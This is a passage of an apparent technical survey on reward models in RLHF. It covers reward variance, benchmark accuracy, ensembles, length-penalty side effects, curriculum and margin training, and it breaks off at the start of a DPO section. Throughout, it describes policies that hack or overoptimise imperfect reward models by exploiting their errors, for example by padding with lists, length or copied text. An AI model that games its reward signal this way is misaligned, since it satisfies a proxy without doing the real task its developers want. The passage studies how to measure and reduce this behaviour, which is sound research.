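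On all three tasks and at all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards better suited to the task. However, the detailed results do not indicate a single mechanism. For T5-small, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one on relevance, higher but less variable rewards on factuality, and lower but more variable rewards on completeness.

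The evidence is also thin. The evaluators' accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than those of the best reward models used in training, and the published settings list a single random seed. Picking the best policy from many runs is also a problem, because only one reward model per task can be the most accurate. If chance decided which policy was best, that policy would usually have been trained with one of the less accurate reward models.

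The paradox might not hold with longer training. To prevent reward hacking, Chen and colleagues stopped each run once its KL divergence passed a threshold, so they compared reward models mainly on early progress, whereas an inaccurate reward model does most of its harm later. Experiments with larger policies suggest that a less accurate reward model can produce faster early gains, but that this advantage can disappear and that greater accuracy helps on average.

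### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain the early advantage by how widely a reward model spreads its scores. For a prompt $x$, the reward variance under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, and reward variance depends on by how much.

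If all the responses that a policy is likely to give receive nearly the same score, making one of them more likely hardly changes the expected reward. The training objective is then almost flat, and the gradient is tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected value of any reward, proxy or gold, by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$V^{-1/3},$$

where $V$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing $V$ by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

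An illustrative case with three responses shows how a perfect ranking can teach slowly:

| Response | Starting probability | Gold reward | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.499 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Nonsense | 0.001 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while model B wrongly prefers nonsense to the mediocre response. Yet the reward variance is only 0.006 under A, compared with 1.0 under B. Suppose the policy has one adjustable logit per response. Gradient ascent on the proxy reward $r$ then changes the expected gold reward $g$ at the rate

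$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(g(y)-\bar g\big),$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar g$ are the averages under the policy. The rate is 0.0125 for A and 0.25 for B, so the less accurate model teaches 20 times faster at the start. Multiplying A's scores by a constant would not put it on an equal footing, because both models already use the full range from −1 to 1. A uses almost all of that range to separate nonsense from everything else, a distinction that hardly matters for a policy that almost never writes nonsense.

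With a KL penalty, a policy trained on A may never match one trained on B. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under A still gives the mediocre response 27% of the time, whereas the best policy under B almost never does.

Razin and colleagues prove a more extreme version for policies of this simple kind. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model improves it arbitrarily slowly, while an almost entirely inaccurate one improves it quickly by scoring one good response far above the rest. The proof shows only that such reward models exist. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well for training and others don't. The problem disappears in best-of-$n$, which uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

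### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

The same two reward models have different effects on a weaker starting policy, which writes nonsense half the time, the mediocre response 49.9% of the time and the good one 0.1% of the time. Gold reward rises at a rate of 0.24 under A but falls at a rate of 0.12 under B, because B shifts the policy from mediocre responses towards nonsense. B worked better than A for the first policy but harms this one, although B's scores are the same.

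Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can also differ between starting policies of equal quality. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never produces the first model's high-scoring response gets the low score almost every time, so it learns almost nothing from that model. It learns quickly from the second model if it does produce that model's high-scoring response.

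Their main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons, drawn either from the policy's own responses or from UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' responses. They also built a proxy with a perfect ranking and low variance by compressing the gaps between gold scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring them:

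| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
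| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on the compressed gold reward improved much more slowly than policies trained with less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative ones partly reflect the compressed reward, which was designed to have perfect accuracy but low variance.

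In longer runs, gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. The more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Policies learned poorly and tended to hack when trained with proxies that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own responses. High variance therefore speeds up training towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including its errors, so a low-variance reward model can delay hacking by slowing all learning, without being any harder to exploit.

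A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. Which reward model produced the highest gold reward depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to gold reward.

The main experiment used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This enlarges small differences, so low reward variance should slow GRPO less than RLOO. Razin and colleagues tried GRPO only with the public reward models, so it is unclear how much less.

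### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link between accuracy and outcome more systematically. They trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy. For every pair, they calculated

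$$\frac{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)}{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)},$$

the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy, as a share of the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy.

The rank correlation between this share and a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of ranked response pairs, was 0.75 under best-of-$n$ and 0.61 under PPO. Accuracy therefore helped, contrary to a general accuracy paradox, but policies trained with equally accurate reward models could perform very differently. Under PPO, the most accurate reward model usually did not produce the best policy.

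If independent, normally distributed noise were the proxy's only fault, accuracy would be enough. Under that assumption, the relation that Wen and colleagues set out works out to a simple formula. For a proxy that ranks random pairs with accuracy $a$, the share of any gain in proxy reward that is real equals

$$\sin^2\!\big(180^\circ\times(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

This gives 21% at an accuracy of 65%, 50% at 75% and 79% at 85%. In the best-of-$n$ experiments, some pairs were far from the predicted curve. With one reward model as gold, gold reward hardly fell at high KL divergence, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Noise alone doesn't produce such a fall, so some proxies must have had errors of another kind, such as those of extremal Goodhart.

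The choice of test pairs also affects how well accuracy predicts the outcome. Accuracy was more predictive for best-of-$n$ when the test paired middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when it paired top responses with middling ones. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, into a range where most responses are good. Drawing the test responses from the policy's own starting model gave no consistent improvement, which is in some tension with Razin and colleagues' emphasis on the policy's own responses. Testing on more than two responses per prompt helped slightly.

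Among leading reward models, higher accuracy can go with worse policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained policies with several reward models and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models' answers. They report a negative correlation between the top reward models' RewardBench scores and the performance of the resulting policies. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which PPO training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

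These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, whose reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they had learned from. Leading reward models have closer scores and differ in their data, base models and training methods, so these differences can easily matter more than small differences in accuracy. Frick and colleagues also suspect a problem with the benchmark's pairs, because developers often make the worse response by altering a good one, which produces errors unlike those a policy makes. Their replacement benchmark includes sets of 32 responses sampled from one model, with known correctness, and tracks whether the reward model's choice gets better or worse as the number of candidates grows. On some coding problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew, which accuracy on single pairs would not have shown.

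### Overfitting to rare comparisons

The loss on held-out comparisons often starts to rise after one epoch of reward model training, so developers tend to stop early. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces this rise to comparisons that are rare in the training data, using an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response has a 73% chance of winning each comparison. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the reward gap between the first two responses. But the third response has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the loss for that comparison keeps shrinking as the third response's score rises, so with enough training the score grows without limit.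 A policy optimised against this reward model will then settle on the third response, whose true reward is 0.

The mistake barely lowers accuracy, because it makes the reward model misrank only about one pair in 1,000 on test data with the same mix of pairs. It does raise the test loss, because the reward model becomes increasingly confident in a wrong ranking.

Stopping early works because a single gradient step from equal scores gives each response a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response would have about 731 wins and 270 losses, a net of +461. The second would have −462 and the third +1. The first response correctly ranks highest, and the third stays close to its starting score because there is little data on it. But training may stop before the reward model has learned the common comparisons properly.

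Iterative data smoothing allows longer training by changing the labels along with the reward model. A label $y$ starts at 1 if response $a$ beat response $a'$, and at 0 otherwise. After each epoch, the procedure moves it towards the reward model's current prediction:

$$y\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,y+\eta\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(a')\big).$$

The reward model learns the right gap between the scores of a common pair before the label has moved much. Its prediction for a rare pair has hardly changed from the initial 50%, so the label drifts towards one half and stops pushing the scores apart. The balance between these effects depends on the learning rates for the reward model and the labels. Zhu and colleagues show that the process can settle only when every label is one half and all scores are equal, so running it long enough would erase what the reward model had learned.

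Zhu and colleagues tested the smoothing method on a dialogue dataset labelled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model, using reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with smoothing kept falling. They also found it helpful to restore the best checkpoint after each epoch, which by itself makes a rising loss less likely. The policy results are more informative, because both methods used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. A 125-million-parameter policy overoptimised within a few thousand PPO steps when trained against the ordinary reward model, but its gold reward kept rising when it was trained against the smoothed one.

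This kind of overfitting could contribute to Chen and colleagues' result, since their most accurate reward models had generally trained for longer. It may also have caused the weaker policy that Raychev and colleagues got from an over-trained judge. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

### Are several reward models safer than one?

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should make each mistake harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores of $k$ reward models. The first takes the mean:

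$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i.$$

Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, $\min_i R_i$. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{UWO}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

For example, suppose that four of five reward models score a bad response 1, and the fifth mistakenly scores it 6. All five score a better response 1.5. The mean ranks the bad response higher, 2 to 1.5. The worst-case rule gives the bad response 1, and the uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda=0.5$ gives it 0, so both rank the better response higher.

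Coste and colleagues built most of their ensembles from five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seed. Under best-of-$n$, the ensembles raised final gold reward over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. There was no overoptimisation in either case when the models' scores were combined by the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but taking their mean did lead to overoptimisation with the wrong labels.

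Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large. With noisy labels, disagreement between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean score, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This may explain why caution helped, since the policy trained on the mean had apparently moved towards responses that some of the reward models overrated.

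Increasing the ensemble from three reward models to four brought a noticeable gain, but adding a fifth helped little. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped at every reward model size they tried, so their benefit adds to that of more parameters. When no larger pretrained model is available, an ensemble also takes less compute than pretraining one, since it needs only several fine-tuning runs.

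In all these ensembles, the reward models shared a pretrained base, and a gold model rather than people supplied the preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They compared ensembles whose reward models differed only in the fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose models also differed in pretraining, and found the second kind more diverse. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

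Ensembles did better when their reward models were pretrained separately. For summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. Both ensembles averaged their reward models' scores, a rule that usually performed at or near the top, so diversity among the reward models mattered more here than a cautious way of combining their scores. Under reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score eventually fell for many single reward models and many ensembles with shared pretraining. It fell for separately pretrained ensembles only when they used the smallest reward models, with 220 million parameters.

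But the ensemble did not stop policies from exploiting errors that all its reward models shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In the summarization data, people had slightly preferred summaries that were longer and summaries that copied more from the source. Training against the ensemble doubled both the length of the policy's summaries and their longest stretch of copied text.

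Adding more reward models would not remove the error they share. If each model's error on a response is $b+e_i$, where $b$ is the shared part and the $e_i$ are independent with variance $s^2$, then the error of the mean of $k$ models is $b$ plus a random part with variance $s^2/k$. Averaging five models cuts the typical size of the random part by more than half but leaves $b$ unchanged. The penalty for disagreement doesn't depend on $b$ either, because $b$ is the same in every score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, that enlarging an ensemble with a shared bias brings the policy closer to the one that is best for the biased average reward.

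Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that agreement among reward models is least informative on outputs far from the training data, where the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Reinforcement learning tends to move the policy toward such outputs.

### When removing one bias moves the policy towards another

A developer who finds a shared error could try to remove it directly, for example by penalising length. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested what else such a penalty changes. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using the reward

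$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

The experiment used four random seeds for each of three penalty strengths, $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. But on TriviaQA, where the policy has to write its own answer, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct. These changes did not occur without the penalty, so the penalty caused them.

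The team's interpretation is less certain. They argue that once longer responses no longer increased the reward, training pushed the policy towards sounding confident, another feature that the reward model scores highly. This is plausible, because expressions of doubt take extra words and reward models tend to score them poorly. But a length penalty discourages those words whether or not the reward model is biased towards confidence, and shorter responses may also leave less room to work out an answer. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and the rise in confidence was small compared with the fall in accuracy.

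Benchmarks can miss such side effects entirely. The team re-examined a published correction that adjusts reward models' scores for length. On one set of responses, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of these had a stronger length bias than before the correction. Best-of-$n$ compares only responses to the same prompt, and the correction lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 3.6 percentage points with one of the reward models.

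The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can rule this out, even if the true reward of every response is known. The proof constructs four starting policies that share one reward model, one correction and one test set, so their benchmark results are identical. Yet the correction works without side effects for one policy, works with a side effect for another, shifts a third onto a different bias, and only lowers true reward for the fourth. The outcome depends on which features each policy can easily change, and the test set contains no information about that.

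The team surveyed 30 published works on removing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that one bias had been removed without another taking its place. Twelve showed that the trained policy improved but did not track enough of its other features. The paper recommends using the corrected reward model in best-of-$n$ or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, then measuring correctness along with length, confidence and flattery.

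## Training the reward model on easy comparisons first

Developers usually shuffle a reward model's comparisons before training. An easy-to-hard curriculum instead starts with pairs in which one response is obviously better and ends with hard pairs, in which the two are close in quality. The argument for this order is that hard pairs are often mislabeled, but a reward model trained only on easy pairs learns little about the differences that matter once the policy stops making obvious mistakes.

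### What hard pairs cost and what they add

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller picks the worse response 45% of the time when the true gap in reward is only 0.2. With many labels per pair, the 55–45 split would show that the gap is small. But most pairs have only one label, and a wrong label has a strong effect on a reward model that already ranks the pair correctly, because the loss gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model's ranking.

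Language models also have trouble labelling the pairs that people find hard. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project, whose labellers had recorded their confidence. The less confident the labellers had been, the less often Llama 3.3 70B agreed with their choice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of suspect labels in public preference datasets at anywhere from very small to nearly 50%, with more disagreement on ambiguous prompts.

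One response is to drop the hard pairs. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on only the half of a dialogue dataset with the lowest average loss. On helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to reference answers 40.7% of the time, compared with 32.0% when the reward model was trained on the full dataset. Training on the half whose loss fluctuated most, which included many pairs that people found hard to tell apart, resulted in 25.3%.

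*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), however, reports that reward models keep most of their accuracy when a moderate share of labels is flipped at random, although they become less confident. Lower confidence means smaller gaps between scores, which Razin and colleagues showed can slow the policy's learning. Random flips are also milder than real errors, which are concentrated in the hard pairs.

Training only on easy pairs has its own cost. A common way to get them is to draw $N$ responses and pair the best with a random one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such data. In their simplest variant, where the rejected response is a separate draw, the learned reward is approximately

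$$(N-1)\log u+\text{constant},$$

where $u$ is the share of responses that are no better than the one being scored. The learned gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 99th is therefore 0.29 for $N=4$ and 1.43 for $N=16$. Larger $N$ makes each comparison more informative, but comparisons among mediocre responses disappear. At $N=2$, one pair in eight has both responses in the bottom half, whereas at $N=16$ it is about one in 131,000. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when they are plentiful.

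Reward model errors on the best responses are especially harmful when a policy is heavily optimised. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses a proxy that reverses the ranking of the best responses but is correct on all others. The policy looks acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows. Comparisons between a good response and a terrible one don't train a reward model to rank good responses against each other.

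In a more hopeful result, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that reward models trained only on easy mathematics and coding problems still helped with hard ones. But "easy" here refers to the problems rather than the comparisons, and two solutions to an easy problem can differ by one subtle mistake.

### How Curriculum-RLAIF builds its stages

Lin and colleagues keep the hard pairs but train the reward model on them last. They use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the preference labels instead of people. They generate pairs whose difficulty they can predict, rather than collecting pairs and then measuring their difficulty.

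They sample responses in two ways. In random sampling, the base model simply answers the prompt. In guided sampling, an added instruction steers it towards a good answer or a bad one. If a user complains about a neighbour's loud music, a model guided to be harmless sympathises, and a model guided to be harmful insults the neighbour. Combining these responses gives four stages, each with a quarter of the prompts:

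1. Contrastive pairs set a response guided to be good against one guided to be bad.
2. The first set of bridging pairs sets an ordinary response against one guided to be bad.
3. The second set of bridging pairs sets a response guided to be good against an ordinary one.
4. Random pairs consist of two ordinary responses, and Llama 3.3 70B picks the better one.

The first three stages need no labeller, since the instructions determine which response should be preferred. GPT-4o checked the bridging pairs and preferred the supposedly worse response in 11% to 15% of pairs written by the 2-billion-parameter model, but in only 1% to 3% of pairs written by the 32-billion-parameter model. The reward model trains on the stages in order with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. PPO then trains the policy against the reward model, with a KL penalty.

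Lin and colleagues tested the method on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation. They compared it with conventional RLAIF, which uses the same number of pairs but only random ones, all labelled by Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o judged each trained policy against its own base model on 1,000 prompts. The table gives average win rates over five runs:

| Base model | Reward model training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
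|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 2 billion | Conventional | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 1, 2 billion | Curriculum | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Conventional | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Curriculum | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Conventional | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Curriculum | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The average gain from the curriculum shrank from 8 percentage points at 2 billion parameters to 5.7 at 8 billion and 4.7 at 32 billion. But the largest policy already won 91% of comparisons without the curriculum, so it had little room to improve. The curriculum reduced the share of comparisons that the policy lost or tied by about the same proportion at every size (47%, 46% and 54%). So the smaller gains don't show that a larger reward model makes the curriculum unnecessary. The results can't rule that out either, because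 the reward model and the policy grew together and each size came from a different model family.

A policy trained only with contrastive pairs did slightly worse on average than one trained conventionally (0.854 against 0.873), even though contrastive pairs have the cleanest labels. This fits the argument that easy pairs are not enough.

### Three other ways to score difficulty

Most curricula score existing pairs instead of building new ones. Lin and colleagues tried three such methods, all of which sort the pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores and train on the largest gaps first. External evaluation takes the scores from a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model. Internal evaluation uses the reward model being trained, which rescores the remaining pairs before each stage. Implicit evaluation uses the score that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities. *Small-Margin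 Preferences Still Matter* (2026) mentions other options, including the gap between ratings that a language model has already given the responses, which requires no extra computation.

With random pairs only, internal evaluation beat conventional training by 2.9 points on average, implicit evaluation by 1.3 and external evaluation by 1.1. External evaluation did worse than conventional training for the 8-billion-parameter model on harmlessness (0.85 against 0.88) and helpfulness (0.87 against 0.90). The larger reward model's scores tracked human labellers' confidence, so they were a reasonable measure of difficulty in general. The problem is more likely that a pair can be easy for a 70-billion-parameter model but hard for a smaller one, which researchers have studied more directly in DPO.

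Internal evaluation takes a lot of compute because the reward model has to score all the pairs, then three quarters of them, then half. Once Lin and colleagues used it with their own four kinds of pairs, internal evaluation performed almost as well as their fixed stages. Sorting strictly by difficulty therefore had no clear advantage over overlapping stages. Lin and colleagues suggest that some variety within each stage may even help the reward model generalise.

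### Is it the order or the pairs?

Curriculum-RLAIF changes both the pairs and their order. Averaging the reported win rates over all three tasks and all three models helps to separate the two:

| Pairs | Order | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | None (conventional) | 0.873 |
| Random only | Easy to hard, internal evaluation | 0.902 |
| All four kinds | Easy to hard, internal evaluation | 0.928 |
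| All four kinds | Four stages, easy to hard | 0.934 |
| All four kinds | Four stages, in random order | 0.866 |
| All four kinds | Four stages, hard to easy | 0.831 |

In the table, ordering the random pairs adds 2.9 points and then switching to the new pairs adds another 2.6, so the two changes contribute almost equally. Order had a much larger effect in the stage experiments. With the stages in random order, the new pairs did no better than conventional training, and putting the stages in the right order added 6.9 points.

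However, that control shuffled whole stages, not individual pairs. Depending on the shuffle, the reward model could still spend the last quarter of its training on crude contrasts between good and terrible responses, and in the reversed order it always does. The low win rates may therefore come from finishing on the wrong data. Random pairs are the only ones in which both responses are ordinary output from the base model, which is close to what the reward model scores when PPO begins. Putting the hardest pairs last therefore also puts the pairs most like the policy's output last. Training on all four kinds of pairs, fully shuffled, would have shown how much the order matters, but Lin and colleagues don't report that run.

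Two alternative designs suggest that the bridging pairs matter too. Replacing them with a gradually changing mixture of contrastive and random pairs gave an average of 0.882. An "anchored" version, in which the model improves or worsens its own earlier response, gave 0.902. The bridging pairs may supply the mid-range comparisons that Pukdee and colleagues found missing from data with wide margins.

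Two other projects come closer to isolating the effect of order. Zhang and colleagues sort all the pairs by the reward model's own margin at the start of each epoch, and also have two reward models filter out suspect pairs for each other. With sorting but no filter, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 73.7%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training on the same pairs and 77.6% for the full method. Sorting added about 7 points whether they flipped none, 20% or 40% of the labels. This suggests that the curriculum doesn't work mainly by protecting the reward model from noise, since its benefit should then have grown as they flipped more labels. The size of the gain is also odd, because they trained for only two epochs and the first ordering came from a reward model that had not yet learned from the data.

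*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a curriculum with shuffled training on the same data, a control that Curriculum-RLAIF lacks, though its reward model scores a robot's progress from camera images. The model trained first on 200,000 pairs with large differences in progress, then on 200,000 with mostly small differences, including a quarter of the large-difference pairs. The curriculum scored 0.9872 on a measure of whether the model ranked moments of a task in the right order, and shuffling the same pairs scored 0.9858, so the training order made almost no difference. These scores left little room for improvement, and the labels came from a formula instead of fallible judges, so the result may not carry over to language. It does show that a curriculum can appear to work when nearly all of the gain comes from the choice of data.

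### Does the curriculum reduce reward hacking?

Lin and colleagues' win rates describe the finished policy, so they don't show how far proxy and gold reward diverged during training, or whether gold reward had already peaked and begun to fall. One would expect a better final policy from a reward model that is harder to exploit, but also from one that is more accurate from the start, or that spreads its scores more widely and so helps the policy learn faster.

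The curriculum made the reward models more accurate. Agreement with human labels on harmlessness rose from 59% to 68% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 71% to 77% for the 8-billion-parameter one. On summaries, accuracy improved most for pairs that human labellers had been unsure about. That is encouraging, since close pairs become more common as the policy improves. But the test pairs came from fixed datasets, and the policy may start producing responses unlike any in those datasets.

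The policies also kept more of their general ability. Conventional training lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 77.0% to 75.4%, while training with the curriculum raised it to 78.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the usual loss to hard, noisy pairs that disturb what the model learned in pretraining, but in their method only the reward model trains on those pairs. Less reward hacking could explain the difference, but so could the policy moving less (a smaller KL divergence), even if the reward was no better.

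No published experiment appears to track proxy and gold reward during policy training for a reward model that learned from easy pairs first. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train one policy against a 3-billion-parameter reward model with clean labels and another against one with 30% of its labels flipped. A separate reward model supplied the gold score. Gold reward kept rising with the clean labels but fell late in training with the noisy ones. The policy trained on the noisy reward also moved further from its starting point, which may account for part of the fall. The experiment supports the claim that label noise leads to overoptimisation, but neither reward model learned from easy pairs first, so it doesn't show whether that training order would prevent the problem.

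Better comparisons may not be enough to prevent hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on pairs that targeted exploits from an earlier run. Its average accuracy was about the same as before. A new policy still hacked it, mostly with different exploits, and quality rose and then fell as the reward climbed.

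### Margins in the reward model's loss

Changing the order determines when a hard pair affects the reward model. Adding a margin to the loss changes how strongly the pair affects it throughout training. The modified loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\mu\big),$$

so the reward model has to separate the responses by more than $\mu$ before the pair's weight falls below one half. Researchers disagree about which pairs should get the larger margin.

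*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, uses a larger margin $\mu$ for easier comparisons. Labellers rated how much better the preferred response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", and $\mu$ rose with the rating. The reward model became more accurate on clearly separated pairs. It also gave more extreme scores, which tended to split responses into two groups. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, used ratings from GPT-4, and accuracy on a dialogue dataset rose only from 60.8% to 61.7%.

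*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite and gives hard pairs the larger margin. It rates a pair as more difficult when the two responses have similar meanings and the reward model barely separates them. With both factors weighted equally, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and a reward gap of 0.2 has a difficulty of 0.68, while a pair with a similarity of 0.3 and a gap of 3 has a difficulty of 0.17. The method then matches all the preferred responses in a batch with all the rejected ones so that the total difficulty is lowest, and derives each pair's margin from that matching.

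Adding a margin has a large effect on what the reward model learns from. If the model separates a pair by only 0.2, the pair has a weight of 0.45 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The margin reinforces the mistake if the label is wrong, and wrong labels are most common on hard pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this kind of noise by flipping close comparisons more often, but for DPO. Li and colleagues tested only random flips. With 20% of the labels flipped, their reward model averaged 76.2% on three tests, compared with 72.4% for the ordinary loss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) suggests combining label correction with a margin. On pairs that were probably mislabelled, its reward models did better with flipped labels, and better still with a margin and softened labels as well.

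Li and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence about overoptimisation. They trained 8-billion-parameter proxies on 40,000 comparisons and used them for best-of-$n$ on 300 unfamiliar prompts, with up to 405 responses per prompt (a KL divergence of 5 nats). A 27-billion-parameter gold model scored the selected responses. Gold reward rose over the whole range with the adaptive margin, but with several of the other training methods it levelled off or declined beyond 2 nats (about 20 responses). The gold model came from the same project as the training comparisons, so it may share some of the proxies' errors, and 5 nats is little optimisation by the standards of PPO. For their own PPO test, they report only benchmark scores, which averaged 58.6 with the adaptive margin and 56.9 with an established reward model of the same size.

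## Example difficulty and model size in direct preference optimisation

Curriculum-RLAIF and the margin methods change what a reward model learns before a policy trains against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains one network both to rank responses and to write them, so the network's size and the order of its training pairs affect both abilities.

### The policy as its own reward model

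Rearranging the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective expresses the reward in terms of the best policy, $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term, in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one score from another. What remains is the implicit reward of the policy being trained:

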